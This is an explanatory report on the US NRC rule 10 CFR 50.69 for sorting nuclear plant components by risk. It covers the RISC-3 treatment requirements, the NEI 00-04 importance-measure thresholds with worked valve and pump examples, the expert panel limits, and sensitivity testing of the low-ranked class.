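Paragraph (d)(2) sets out the requirements that still apply to RISC-3 items. The owner must ensure "with reasonable confidence" that each item can still do its safety-related job under design-basis conditions throughout its service life. Those conditions include earthquakes and the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. The owner must inspect and test the items periodically and correct, in good time, any condition that would stop them working. For significant problems, the owner must also look for the cause and act to prevent a recurrence.

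The term "reasonable confidence" deliberately differs from "reasonable assurance", an older phrase in nuclear regulation, and sets a lower standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reasonable assurance that a plant as a whole adequately protects the public, and NRC analysts use the same phrase for what special treatment provides for individual items. The NRC describes reasonable confidence as "somewhat reduced" compared with the relatively high confidence that special treatment gives, and puts no figure on either.

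As at South Texas, the practical difference is in the evidence required. The owner of a RISC-1 valve motor that has to work in hot steam must follow the NRC's qualification rules, while the owner of a RISC-3 motor in the same conditions needs only enough data or information for a technical judgment that it would work.

The standard for each RISC-3 item can be lower without lowering the standard for the plant, because the plant can tolerate the loss of any one of these items. The Commission specified "individually" and acknowledged that RISC-3 items can be safety significant collectively, which is why it kept a treatment requirement for them. RISC-4 items have no such requirement, but any rules outside the list of exemptions still apply to them.

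### New duties for important equipment

The owner must check that the treatment each RISC-1 and RISC-2 item receives supports the assumptions used to sort it. The check matters most for accidents worse than the plant's design allowed for. Suppose the PRA gives a pump a 5 percent chance of failing in a flooded room, although the pump was not designed for flooding. The owner needs a technical basis for the 5 percent. Without one, the owner must develop it, improve the pump's treatment or stop taking credit for the pump in the PRA.

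Industry commenters called this an unnecessary burden because RISC-1 items already receive full special treatment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that special treatment covers design-basis conditions, while a PRA often relies on equipment working outside those conditions. It added that it did not intend to simply extend the quality-assurance programme to those further conditions. It expected the work to be modest because owners should already have the evidence in their PRA records.

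Owners must also monitor the performance of RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment and report to the NRC any event or condition that prevented, or would have prevented, an item from performing a safety significant function. But the defect-reporting rules for RISC-1 do not apply to RISC-2. The Commission reasoned that RISC-2 items either start disturbances that become dangerous only after several other failures, or back up RISC-1 equipment, and that no defect in them would call for immediate action. It pointed out that even its station blackout rule had been a cost-effective improvement, not an emergency measure.

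So the old label still affects how a component is treated after the sorting. Two pumps with identical FV and RAW can receive quite different treatment because only one appears in the analysis of a design-basis accident. The rule removes much of the excess treatment required for safety-related components but adds comparatively little for nonsafety-related ones.

### Why an owner must sort whole systems

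The owner may choose which systems to sort but must sort every component in a chosen system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted owners to identify all of a system's functions before judging any part of it. An owner who looked at a valve alone, for example, might see that it lets water in but miss that it may also be part of the containment barrier when closed. The requirement also prevents an owner from picking out the expensive safety-related parts and never looking for RISC-2 items in the same system.

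Owners can choose which systems to sort, but an item often ranks low because other equipment would cover for it, and that equipment may be in a system the owner has not sorted. If that equipment's performance slipped, the low ranking would no longer be justified. The Commission therefore applied the duties on assumed performance and monitoring to important equipment that the PRA relies on, whether or not the owner has sorted its system. Several commenters complained that this would require an enormous programme just to relax the requirements on a few systems. The Commission kept these duties because otherwise an owner could not show that the increase in risk stayed small.

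### Keeping the sorting current

Before dropping any requirement, the owner must document why the item belongs in its class. Paragraph (e) then requires the owner to review changes to the plant, its operating practices, and relevant experience at this and other plants, and to update the PRA, the sorting and the treatment as appropriate. The owner must do this at least once every two refuelling outages, which at most US plants means every three to four years. The 2003 proposal had set a maximum of 36 months, but the Commission changed it after owners asked for an interval that better fitted their schedules.

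For RISC-3 items, the owner compares inspection and test data with the failure rates assumed when estimating the increase in risk. If actual failures approach or exceed those rates, the owner must adjust the treatment or the sorting. Ordinary tests may miss a valve that would jam only under accident pressure. The main dispute over the rule was partly about whether owners had to test for such failures.

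### The dispute over RISC-3 treatment

When the NRC published the proposal in 2003, it asked whether the requirements for RISC-3 should be more detailed. The states and public interest groups said yes, because they thought the proposed wording was too weak to give any reasonable confidence. Some commenters pointed to the industry's past trouble with substandard parts and to the danger of common-cause failures. The states and public interest groups also generally wanted the NRC to approve each owner's treatment programme in advance, since the equipment was still safety-related.

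Most industry commenters held that the proposal was already too prescriptive. They argued that the items were unimportant, that the NRC would have approved the method that showed this, and that inspectors could deal with any problems. In their view, if the sorting was sound, detailed treatment rules would add cost and very little safety.

Some of the industry's comments weakened its own case. Several commenters believed that "exercising" a pump or valve, or briefly running or moving it, would be enough to show that it could work in an accident. Another thought RISC-3 electrical equipment would be exempt from concerns about ageing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected both readings. Experience had shown that exercising was not enough. Timing a motor-operated valve as it opened and closed was somewhat more informative, but still inadequate. The NRC had already changed its rules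 to make owners periodically verify that such valves could work under design-basis conditions. Mario Bonaca of the advisory committee had worried about these valves in 2001.

The Commission concluded that some owners might not apply the rule as it intended. One might have expected it to add detail. Instead it removed most of what the proposal contained, including its requirements for a design control process, and stated the result that owners had to achieve. It then added a few specific safeguards where the comments had exposed a gap:

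- The treatment of RISC-3 items must be consistent with the sorting process, including the estimate of how much risk would rise.
- Replacement parts in pressure equipment must still meet the requirements on fracture toughness, a material's resistance to breaking at a small flaw. An industry commenter had argued that this was not a design matter. The Commission replied that brittle parts could fail together in an earthquake.
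- Owners must find the cause of significant problems and prevent a repeat, a change that drew on language from the Nuclear Energy Institute.

Treatment rules are needed even when the sorting is sound, and the consistency requirement addresses the reason. The sorting depends on failure probabilities, and for safety-related items those come largely from equipment that has always had special treatment. If a change in treatment makes the probabilities worse, the sorting may no longer be sound. One industry commenter argued that raising the failure rates in the PRA and recalculating would take care of this. But others acknowledged that PRAs rarely include common-cause failures across different systems, or the kinds of degradation a change in treatment might cause, and recalculating can't reveal failures that the model leaves out.

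The Commission also did not accept that special treatment makes no difference. Some commenters cited evidence, of the kind STP had used, that commercial and safety-related equipment fail at similar rates. The Commission answered that one study, never submitted for its formal review, could not support so broad a conclusion. It assumed that RISC-3 items might fail more often and that nobody could predict by how much. It justified the rule by arguing that the sorting would limit the consequences of those failures and that feedback would reveal any decline in reliability.

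That makes feedback important, and critics raised a valid concern about it that the final rule only partly addressed. Industry commenters said plants could already share their experience of failures through existing programmes, so the NRC needed no new one. The Commission observed that the rule itself would end some of those programmes for RISC-3 equipment, and responded by stating explicitly that owners must take their own plant's operating experience into account. This helps owners notice problems at their own plants, but does less to help other plants with the same equipment.

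The Commission also refused to review RISC-3 treatment in advance. It planned to inspect a sample of the plants that adopted the rule, mainly to examine the sorting and the important equipment. For RISC-3, inspectors would look for weaknesses in the overall programme and for common-cause problems. Several commenters said the rule would no longer adequately protect the public. The Commission disagreed, but its conclusion depends on owners implementing the rule effectively.

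### Proposed changes in 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not amended § 50.69 as of July 2026, and the official text still cited the November 2004 notice as its only source. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and two of the resulting proposals would affect the rules around § 50.69.

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026, does not list § 50.69 among its major changes. But it would delete Appendix A to Part 100, which § 50.69 cites for the earthquake tests an owner may drop, so the NRC would need at least to correct the reference. The proposed definition of "design-basis event" could matter more. Draft guidance issued with it sets numerical thresholds for which events count. If a very rare accident fell outside them, equipment that exists only for that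 accident might lose its safety-related label without being sorted under § 50.69. The NRC would also let owners propose risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements more generally, which might give them another way to get some of the same relief.

A separate proposal that followed in September would revise the reporting of defects and non-emergency events and grade earthquake design requirements by risk, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026). Section 50.69 already relaxes requirements on all three subjects for RISC-3 components. If the NRC lightens them for every plant, an owner gains less by sorting components.

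Neither proposal is final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists expected final-rule dates of 26 February 2027 for the July package and 31 March 2027 for the September one. The February date is two months later than the December date quoted in the first section. The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that it lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from government reactor demonstrations. It does not cover sorting equipment.

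## Sorting one valve and one pump system under the industry guideline

The 2004 rule requires a sorting process but sets no cut-offs for FV or RAW. Owners take those from the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2005 guideline, NEI 00-04. The NRC endorsed the guideline in May 2006 in Regulatory Guide 1.201, which it labelled "for trial use" so that it could revise the guide after the first applications, but it has not done so. The NRC's web page *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in February 2026, lists the 2006 version as current, with a note that a June 2025 review found issues for future consideration. *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (Biro, Circle and colleagues, 2025) explains that NRC staff still typically check an owner's proposed process against the guideline.

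An owner may propose another method, but an owner who relies on the guideline has to follow all of it. The NRC also warned owners not to copy the guideline's worked examples without checking that they fit their own plants.

The process has eight steps. The analyst gathers the plant's documents and risk studies, defines a system and its functions, ranks the components by risk, and checks defense in depth. The analyst then ranks the functions, tests what would happen if all the low-ranked items became less reliable, and takes the results to the expert panel. The last step converts the panel's decisions about functions into classes for individual components.

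### Functions first

The analyst draws a boundary around one system and lists every function the system performs, using the design documents, maintenance records and the PRA. The PRA is needed because it may include uses of the system that its designers never intended. The analyst must then assign every component with an identification tag to at least one function. If a component fits none of them, the analyst adds a function for it, such as filling and draining the system.

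Components on the boundary between two systems can be hard to sort. For example, a length of cooling-water pipe inside a ventilation cooler may be tagged as part of the ventilation system. The analyst can judge how a break would affect the ventilation, but not how it would affect the cooling water until someone sorts that system too. Until then, the pipe has no class and keeps its existing treatment.

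If the system plays no part in preventing or limiting a severe accident, the risk ranking stops and that system's functions are candidates for low significance. They still have to pass the defense-in-depth check and the panel's review. For all other systems, the analyst then uses the numerical risk results.

### The three thresholds

A component becomes a candidate for high safety significance if it exceeds any one of these values:

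- a total FV of 0.005, adding up every basic event that represents the component, including common-cause events;
- a RAW of 2 for any basic event in which the component fails by itself;
- a RAW of 20 for any common-cause event that includes the component.

The analyst can reasonably add the FV values for a single component's failures. A minimal cut set rarely contains two failures of the same valve, so the failures' shares of the risk barely overlap. For RAW, the analyst takes the highest value instead of adding, since each RAW is already calculated as if the component had failed. Adding FV values across different components would count some risk twice.

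Common-cause events get a higher RAW threshold because they remove two or more components at once, which nearly always raises risk more than losing one. Almost every group in the plant would exceed a threshold of 2. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls its threshold of 20 conservative but gives no calculation for it. It took the other two values from earlier applications that regulators had accepted. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had complained in 2000 that such thresholds had no firm basis, and the guideline does not supply one.

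An event exactly at both thresholds, with an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2, has a failure probability of about 1 in 200, according to the identity in the first section, RAW = 1 + FV(1 − p)/p. Components that fail more often than that reach the FV threshold first, while those that fail less often reach the RAW threshold first. For common-cause events, the crossover is at about 1 in 3,800.

The invented plant's very reliable valve has a RAW of 6 and a tiny FV. It is a candidate for high significance under these thresholds, but South Texas would have ranked it medium.

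### Valve A

The guideline's numerical example is a motor-operated valve, valve A, which works alongside two similar valves, B and C. The PRA represents valve A with six basic events.

| Failure | FV | RAW, valve A alone | RAW, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | |
| Valve A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | |
| Valve A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | |
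| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | | 4.9 |
| Value for the test | 0.01082 (sum) | 1.7 (highest) | 54 (highest) |
| Threshold | 0.005 | 2 | 20 |

Valve A exceeds two of the three thresholds, and exceeding either one would have been enough. Its total FV is more than twice the threshold of 0.005, but no single event has an FV above 0.005, so an analyst who checked the events one by one would have concluded that the valve was below the FV threshold.

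Failing to open and being closed for maintenance have the same RAW because the plant is without the valve either way. Their FVs differ because the valve is closed for maintenance more often than it fails to open. Solving the identity for p gives about 1 in 200 for maintenance and 1 in 350 for failure to open.

The failure of all three valves has a probability of only about 1 in 13,000, and its FV is below the threshold, but its RAW of 54 is above the RAW threshold. Because this event includes valves B and C, they also become candidates for high significance, whatever their own figures are. If the analyst had looked only at valve A's independent failures, its RAW of 1.7 would have been below the threshold, and its FV would have been 0.00552, just above the FV threshold.

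The analyst also has to record why the valve is important. Failures to open account for 0.0073 of the total FV, while failures to remain closed contribute almost nothing. Whoever decides how to test the valve needs to know this, because a test showing that it closes tightly would provide little evidence about whether it will open.

A component can also matter because it can start accidents, which some PRA software leaves out of the importance measures. In that case, the analyst treats the component as a candidate for high significance if it could directly cause a "complicated" initiating event with an FV above 0.005. Complicated events, such as the loss of all feedwater, shut the reactor down and also damage a key safety function. If the PRA has no common-cause event for a component, the analyst must consider whether it should.

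### Checking for hidden importance

A component that passes all three thresholds isn't yet low. The analyst changes some of the PRA's least certain numbers and calculates the importance measures again. For the risk of accidents that start inside the plant, there are five standard runs:

- all human error probabilities at their 95th percentile, then at their 5th;
- all common-cause probabilities at their 95th percentile, then at their 5th;
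- no equipment out of service for maintenance.

Suppose operators can start a backup by hand if a pump fails, and the PRA assumes that they nearly always succeed. The pump then looks unimportant because the backup is almost always available. Setting human error at its 95th percentile increases the contribution of the cut set in which both the pump and the operators fail, which raises the pump's FV. Lowering the error rates can also raise the FV of other equipment. If human errors make up much of the total risk, reducing them shrinks the total, so equipment failures that involve no operators make up a larger share of what remains.

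The run without maintenance would lower valve A's FV by 0.0035. That leaves 0.0073 before adjusting for the smaller total, so the valve would still rank high.

An inflated estimate elsewhere in the model can hide a component's importance in the same way. If a pessimistic analysis of internal flooding contributes 80 percent of the CDF, a component with an FV of 0.02 among the other accidents has an FV of only 0.004 overall. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore recommends calculating the measures with and without the dominant contributor in such cases.

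Owners must add further runs for doubts specific to their PRA. In one case, described in NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* (2019), the approval for a Duke Energy plant in North Carolina, a standard run took the place of better analysis. Reviewers had found that the plant's flooding model relied on alarms to alert the operators but did not list the alarms or match them to the flooded areas. Duke replied that its assumed timing was a reasonable upper bound and that the standard run with human error at the 95th percentile would make up for the missing detail. The NRC accepted this.

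That was lenient, because the analyst reports a high result from a sensitivity run to the expert panel, which may still rank the component low. In 2001, Stephen Rosen gave stricter advice, which was to put borderline items straight into the higher category.

### Fire, earthquake, weather and shutdown

The analyst repeats the ranking for fire, earthquakes, other external hazards such as tornadoes and floods, and periods when the reactor is shut down. Keeping the five rankings separate prevents a rough, pessimistic earthquake estimate from outweighing a careful estimate of pump failures. An owner without a PRA for one of these hazards or for shutdown can use a cruder study.

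| Source of risk | Method without a PRA | What ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events at power | None allowed | Whatever exceeds a threshold in the PRA |
| Fire | Fire-induced vulnerability evaluation (FIVE) | Anything that helps in a fire scenario the study could not dismiss, or whose absence would bring a dismissed scenario back |
| Earthquake | Seismic margin analysis | Everything on the chosen paths to safe shutdown |
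| Other external hazards | Screening study | The same rule as for fire |
| Shutdown | Shutdown safety plan | The main system for each key safety function and its first alternative, and anything whose failure would start a shutdown accident |

These studies show whether the plant can cope with a hazard, but they don't produce a CDF, so they can't be used to calculate FV or RAW. Instead, the analyst ranks anything the study relies on as high. For example, a barrier that protects equipment from objects thrown by a tornado ranks high under a screening study, even though a PRA might rank it low because tornadoes are rare at the site or because the equipment behind it matters little.

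Shearon Harris had PRAs for internal events and fire and used the cruder methods for everything else. Every item on its list of equipment for safe shutdown after an earthquake therefore ranks high, regardless of how sturdy it is or how rare a damaging earthquake would be. Duke had also implied in its application that it could ignore tornadoes, external floods and similar hazards because an earlier study had ruled them all out. When the NRC questioned this, Duke agreed to check each component to see whether the study's conclusion would still hold without it.

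The NRC and the industry both call the cruder methods more conservative, which is clearly right for equipment on the lists. But anything that isn't on the chosen path to safe shutdown automatically ranks low for earthquakes. Some of that equipment might have ranked as important in a PRA, so how conservative the method is depends on how complete the list is.

Where an owner has a PRA for one of these hazards, the process is nearly the same as for internal events, with a few additions. The fire runs include one in which nobody puts the fire out by hand, and the earthquake runs include one in which all the equipment in an area tends to fail together because it is exposed to the same shaking. An earthquake PRA may leave out items that are too sturdy to fail. Those items have no importance measures and could easily end up in a low class, so the Nuclear Energy Institute specifies that they must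 stay sturdy whatever class they receive.

If a hazard's core damage frequency (CDF) is less than 1 percent of the CDF from internal events, every component in that hazard's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can be rated low in safety significance for that hazard.

### Combining the hazards

A component may rank high for one hazard that hardly contributes to the plant's total risk. To put such results in proportion, the analyst weights the measures by each hazard's share of the CDF:

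Integrated FV = Σ(FVⱼ × CDFⱼ) / ΣCDFⱼ

Integrated RAW = 1 + Σ((RAWⱼ − 1) × CDFⱼ) / ΣCDFⱼ

Here j indexes the hazards that have a PRA. The same formulas apply to LERF. A hypothetical pump might have the following figures.

| Hazard | CDF per year | Pump's FV | Pump's RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Fire | 4×10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| Earthquake | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 8 |
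| Integrated | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.00265 | 1.6 |

The pump's earthquake values are far over the thresholds, but earthquakes cause only a twentieth of the total risk, and both integrated values are below the thresholds. The panel may then rank the pump low. If the earthquake CDF were 4×10⁻⁶, the integrated values would be 0.0062 and 2.4, and the panel would have to rank it high.

The integrated FV equals the FV an analyst would get by combining all the hazards in one model. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns against relying on it alone, because estimates for fires and earthquakes tend to be more pessimistic than those for internal events. Even so, the integrated FV determines whether the panel has a choice. As a safeguard, a component that ranks high for internal events keeps that ranking even if its integrated FV is low.

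An owner without an earthquake PRA would not do this calculation. If the pump were on the path to safe shutdown, it would rank high and keep that rank. Switching to a PRA could allow a lower rank, but the owner would first need a new licence amendment.

### Core spray pumps and the defense-in-depth matrix

If a safety-related item has ranked low so far, the analyst next asks, without considering probabilities, what protection would remain if the item did not work. The Nuclear Energy Institute illustrates this with a boiling-water reactor's low-pressure core spray pumps, which supply water to the core once reactor pressure has fallen. The example assumes that the PRA has already ranked the pumps low.

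The analyst lists each design-basis event in which the plant would need the pumps, and counts the other ways of preventing core damage in that event. The count leaves out any low-ranked equipment in the same system that is identical to the pumps. The more often an event is likely to happen, the more of these other ways must remain. A "train" is one complete set of equipment that can do the job, and a "redundant system" has at least two trains. Trains are "diverse" if they do the job in different ways.

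| Event | Expected frequency | Least that must remain | What remains without core spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | At least once in 10 years | Three diverse trains or two redundant systems | High-pressure injection, isolation cooling, main feedwater, condensate, and low-pressure injection after automatic depressurisation |
| Stuck-open relief valve | Once in 10 to 100 years | One train and one redundant system | Low-pressure injection after depressurisation, plus high-pressure injection with control rod drive cooling |
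| Loss of one safety-related DC supply | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Two diverse trains | One train of low-pressure injection, plus high-pressure injection or isolation cooling |
| Large pipe break | Less than once in 1,000 years | One redundant automatic system | Low-pressure injection, which is automatic and has at least two trains |

The pumps meet the requirement in every row, so they keep their low ranking. Their margin is largest after an ordinary reactor trip and smallest after the loss of a DC supply, where the example has exactly the two trains required. Failing to meet the requirement in any row would have made them candidates for high significance.

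The matrix check is firmer than the PRA because it counts the remaining trains, and adjusting a failure rate can't change that count. But low-pressure injection appears in all four rows, and the analyst may count it even if its own equipment is in a low class. If the owner later sorts the system that provides low-pressure injection, at a plant where core spray is automatic and has two trains, the owner could count core spray as the backup for a large pipe break. Each system could then rank low partly because of the other. The guideline requires an owner who sorts in stages to check whether a later decision has weakened the defense in depth behind an earlier one, but the main protection is the test in which all low-ranked items become less reliable together.

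### The containment questions

The matrix covers only core damage. For the containment, the analyst answers a set of yes-or-no questions about each low-ranked safety-related item. If any answer is yes, the item becomes a candidate for high significance.

- Can it start an accident in which reactor coolant escapes through a connected low-pressure system outside the containment, or do much to limit one?
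- Can it isolate a damaged steam generator after one of its tubes ruptures?
- Does it help to close an opening more than two inches across that connects directly to the containment atmosphere?
- Does it help to close an opening more than three-eighths of an inch across that is part of the reactor's cooling circuit?
- Does it support the igniters that burn off hydrogen in certain types of containment?
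- Is it part of the only means of keeping the containment intact in the long term after core damage, if the CDF and LERF calculations don't cover that job?

The two questions about openings don't cover openings that are locked closed or that workers can operate only locally. The NRC added that the questions apply to electrical penetrations, air locks and equipment hatches as well as pipes.

These size limits differ from those for dropping leak tests, and the NRC insists that owners treat them separately. A 1.5-inch valve on a line open to the containment atmosphere is small enough to rank low but too big to be exempt from leak testing on size alone. It would have to meet one of the rule's other conditions to be exempt.

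The matrix and these questions apply only to safety-related items. Other equipment can reach the higher class through the risk rankings or the panel, but not through the defense-in-depth check.

### What the expert panel can change

The panel needs at least five experts who between them cover plant operation, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and PRA. The operations expert must be qualified as a senior reactor operator. One person may cover more than one field, although the Nuclear Energy Institute cautions against relying too heavily on any one member's judgment. At Shearon Harris, Duke also required at least three members with five years at the plant and at least one with three years of work on its PRA. Training familiarizes members with the PRA's assumptions and limits, but most will not be able to check the model themselves.

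The panel tries to reach consensus and records any disagreement, but it can decide by simple majority. On a panel of five, three members can decide whether a component keeps its special treatment.

They can raise a ranking much more freely than they can lower one. Duke's process at Shearon Harris, which the NRC found consistent with the guideline, sets out the limits. It also specifies which findings about a component make its whole function high, as well as the component itself.

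| Reason for the high ranking | Can the panel lower it? | Does the whole function become high? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the internal events PRA | No | Yes |
| Thresholds in a PRA for fire, earthquake or other external hazards | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity run | Yes | No |
| Integrated measures | No | Yes |
| Fire, earthquake or other hazard study without a PRA | No | No |
| Shutdown safety plan | No | No |
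| Defense-in-depth matrix | No | Yes |
| Containment questions | No | Yes |

The panel can lower a ranking that came from a fire or earthquake PRA only if the integrated measures and the rest of the process support the change. If they don't, the panel's only other option is to decide that the analysis did not represent the component properly and send the component back through the process, which may then put it in a lower class. This provision is sensible for correcting real mistakes, but it also lets a determined panel reopen a result it dislikes.

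For a safety-related function that has ranked low everywhere, the panel considers what its loss would do to the plant. It has to be satisfied that

1. the failure would not directly cause an accident that the PRA left out as too rare;
2. the failure would not cause a coolant leak too large for the normal supply to make up;
3. the failure would not disable a basic safety function, directly or indirectly, for example by flooding nearby equipment;
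4. the emergency procedures do not depend on the item as the only means of carrying out an action needed to limit an accident;
5. those procedures do not depend on it as the only means of keeping the containment intact in the long term, monitoring the plant after an accident or planning the emergency response off site;
6. the plant could still reach and maintain safe shutdown, and the item does not matter much during shutdown or changes of operating mode;
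7. if the item is a barrier to radioactive material, its failure would not lead to protective measures off site.

The guideline lists these seven points for the panel to "consider". When the NRC asked Duke how it would use them at Shearon Harris, Duke confirmed that a function must rank high if the panel cannot confirm all seven. This is much stricter than the weighted questions at South Texas, where a low total could outweigh one worrying answer unless an override applied. The seventh point also partly answers William Shack's 2001 objection that questions about core damage and early release would miss a filter system for smaller releases.

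The guideline originally limited the panel's review of risk information to active functions, such as pumping or opening. The NRC extended the review to passive functions, such as holding pressure. A separate method ranks pipes by their passive functions.

The panel does not have to assess safety margins, although the rule requires owners to maintain them. The Nuclear Energy Institute reasons that the rule changes only how an owner looks after equipment, so the margins in its design remain. That is true on the day of the change, but the panel will not have assessed whether a valve still has its margin after fifteen years of lighter maintenance. The inspection programme has to check that.

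### From functions back to components

Once the panel has approved the functions, each component takes the class of the most important function it supports, so a component that supports five low functions and one high function is classed as high.

Because valve A ranks high in safety importance, so does the function of delivering flow, and so do the pumps, valves and instruments on the same path, including some that don't warrant it. The owner can accept this or examine the path in detail and ask the panel to rank those components again. A component can rank low if its failure would not stop the function, as with a valve locked open, a drain line too narrow to divert much water, or an instrument that no one needs for diagnosis. This takes engineering time and a second panel session, so an owner will do it only where the special treatment costs enough to justify the effort.

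Components in the core spray system could end up in different classes. The pumps supply water at low pressure, and they become RISC-3 if nothing else makes that function high in safety significance. But the spray line runs from the reactor through the containment wall, and a motor-operated valve on it typically opens to let water in and closes to keep reactor coolant from escaping. The closing function would probably mean a yes to at least one containment question, which would make the valve RISC-1.

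A component can rank high in safety importance even if it supports only low-ranked functions, and one that supports a high-ranked function doesn't always have to rank high. At Shearon Harris, a pump on the list of equipment for safe shutdown after an earthquake ranks high without affecting the rest of its system. But if an item ranks high in the internal events probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the whole function it supports ranks high too.

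### When the risk model changes

Owners update their PRAs regularly, and each update changes the importance measures. As the first section showed, a component's scores can rise simply because the rest of the plant has become safer. To avoid moving components into a higher category for that reason, the Nuclear Energy Institute tells owners to also look at absolute importance when they review an earlier classification. Absolute importance is the CDF multiplied by either FV or (RAW − 1).

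The invented plant's valve has a RAW of 1.5. At a CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, its absolute importance by RAW is 0.5 × 2×10⁻⁵, or 1×10⁻⁵ a year. If improvements elsewhere reduce the CDF to 8×10⁻⁶, the valve's RAW rises to 2.25, which is over the threshold, but its absolute importance is 1.25 × 8×10⁻⁶, which is still 1×10⁻⁵. Losing the valve would add as much risk as before, so it can stay in the low class. It would move up if its RAW crossed the threshold and its absolute importance also increased.

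This correction applies only to components that the owner has already sorted. An owner who made the improvements first and then sorted the valve would use the ordinary thresholds, find a RAW of 2.25, and rank the valve high. The same valve in the same plant could therefore keep or lose its special treatment depending on which step the owner took first.

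## If every low-class component failed more often

FV and RAW measure the effect of changing one component while the rest of the plant stays the same. But an owner who adopts the 2004 rule may relax treatment for thousands of components, and a cheaper way of buying or maintaining valves affects every valve handled that way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had warned in 2000 that a group of components can matter even if none of its members does. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between a group's importance and its members' scores, so analysts can't work out the group's importance from those scores. The industry guideline therefore adds a test of the whole low class.

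### Raising every failure probability together

The analyst multiplies the failure probability of every low-ranked component in the probabilistic risk assessment by a chosen factor, then recalculates core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests a factor of 3 to 5, which also applies to common-cause events. The analyst runs the test for the system under review and again for everything the owner has sorted so far, then revisits both results after the panel makes its final decisions.

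The limits on the increase are in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC announced its current version, revision 3, in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). An owner has to meet the limits in both rows.

| Increase per year | NRC considers it without a calculated total | NRC considers it only if the total is low enough | NRC would not normally consider it |
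|---|---|---|---|
| CDF | Below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |
| LERF | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, if total LERF is below 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ |

The NRC calls these boundaries indicative and keeps some discretion when it reviews a change itself. Owners who approve their own changes can't count the guidelines as met if they exceed a limit, though they may ask the NRC to review the case. Sorting under 10 CFR 50.69 works much like self-approval once the NRC has accepted the method, so the limits are probably firmer for the owner than for the NRC.

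The test covers only what the PRA contains, and at South Texas the PRA had ranked only about 6 percent of the items. The test also omits any hazard the owner studied by a cruder method. The Nuclear Energy Institute reasons that everything such a study relies on ranks high, so its treatment doesn't change. NRC's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2002), the transcript of a February 2002 meeting, records William Shack of the advisory committee questioning this. An earthquake margin study protects the chosen paths to safe shutdown, but equipment on other paths could become less reliable without affecting any calculated number. Doug True, a consultant at ERIN Engineering who was helping the industry with the guideline, conceded that the method missed "a small slice" of the increase.

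A larger gap exists even when the owner has an earthquake PRA. True said that the factor would apply only to random failures, not to the fragility curves, which give the chance that shaking of a certain strength will break a component. The 2005 guideline also mentions only random and common-cause failures. Yet an owner may drop earthquake qualification tests for RISC-3 items, and if that led to weaker equipment, the effect would be in the fragility curves.

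### Sixty valves

Suppose the invented plant, with its CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, has sixty low-ranked valves. Each fails twice in 1,000 demands and has an FV of 0.001 and a RAW of 1.5. If no two are in the same cut set, each contributes 2×10⁻⁸ a year to the CDF, and all sixty contribute 1.2×10⁻⁶. Tripling their failure probabilities adds twice that amount, or 2.4×10⁻⁶, and multiplying them by 5 adds 4.8×10⁻⁶. Both increases are acceptable at a plant with this CDF. The factor of ten that South Texas used would add 1.08×10⁻⁵, just over the limit.

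Suppose the valves back each other up in pairs, so that an accident requires both valves in a pair to fail. Each of the thirty cut sets still contributes 2×10⁻⁸ a year, and every valve has the same FV and RAW as before. But tripling both failure probabilities multiplies a cut set's contribution by 3 × 3 = 9, and multiplying them by 5 raises it by a factor of 25.

| Arrangement | Contribution now | Increase at factor 3 | Increase at factor 5 |
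|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty valves in separate cut sets | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 2.4×10⁻⁶ | 4.8×10⁻⁶ |
| Sixty valves in thirty pairs | 0.6×10⁻⁶ | 4.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.44×10⁻⁵ |

The paired valves contribute half as much risk today, but if failure rates rise by a factor of 5, they add three times as much and exceed the limit. The owner could not have seen this from the individual scores.

The paired valves also show that a low ranking can depend on the treatment the owner is about to remove. Tripling the failure probabilities gives a total CDF of 2.48×10⁻⁵, which is acceptable. But if the analyst recalculated the importance measures with those probabilities, each valve would have an FV of 0.0073 and a RAW of 2.2, and all sixty would rank high. Each valve ranked low because its partner was reliable under special treatment. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that importance measures from this test can provide insight,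 but an owner whose CDF and LERF stay within the limits doesn't have to sort the components again.

Keeping special treatment on one valve in each pair would avoid most of the problem. Each cut set would then grow by a factor of only 3 or 5, and the total increase would be 1.2×10⁻⁶ or 2.4×10⁻⁶. An analyst couldn't find this solution from FV and RAW because both valves in a pair have the same scores. A method that chooses a whole set of components at once could find it. *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) describes difficulties in using importance measures to classify components and compares these measures with one such method, Top Event Prevention Analysis, which works from success paths.

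The ninefold increase assumes that the two valves still fail independently. Thomas Kress, another committee member, suggested in 2002 that it might be better to treat the low class like a group exposed to common-cause failure, by raising one component's failure probability and calculating the chance that the others fail with it. True replied that the test assumed only that each component became more likely to fail, not that they all failed together.

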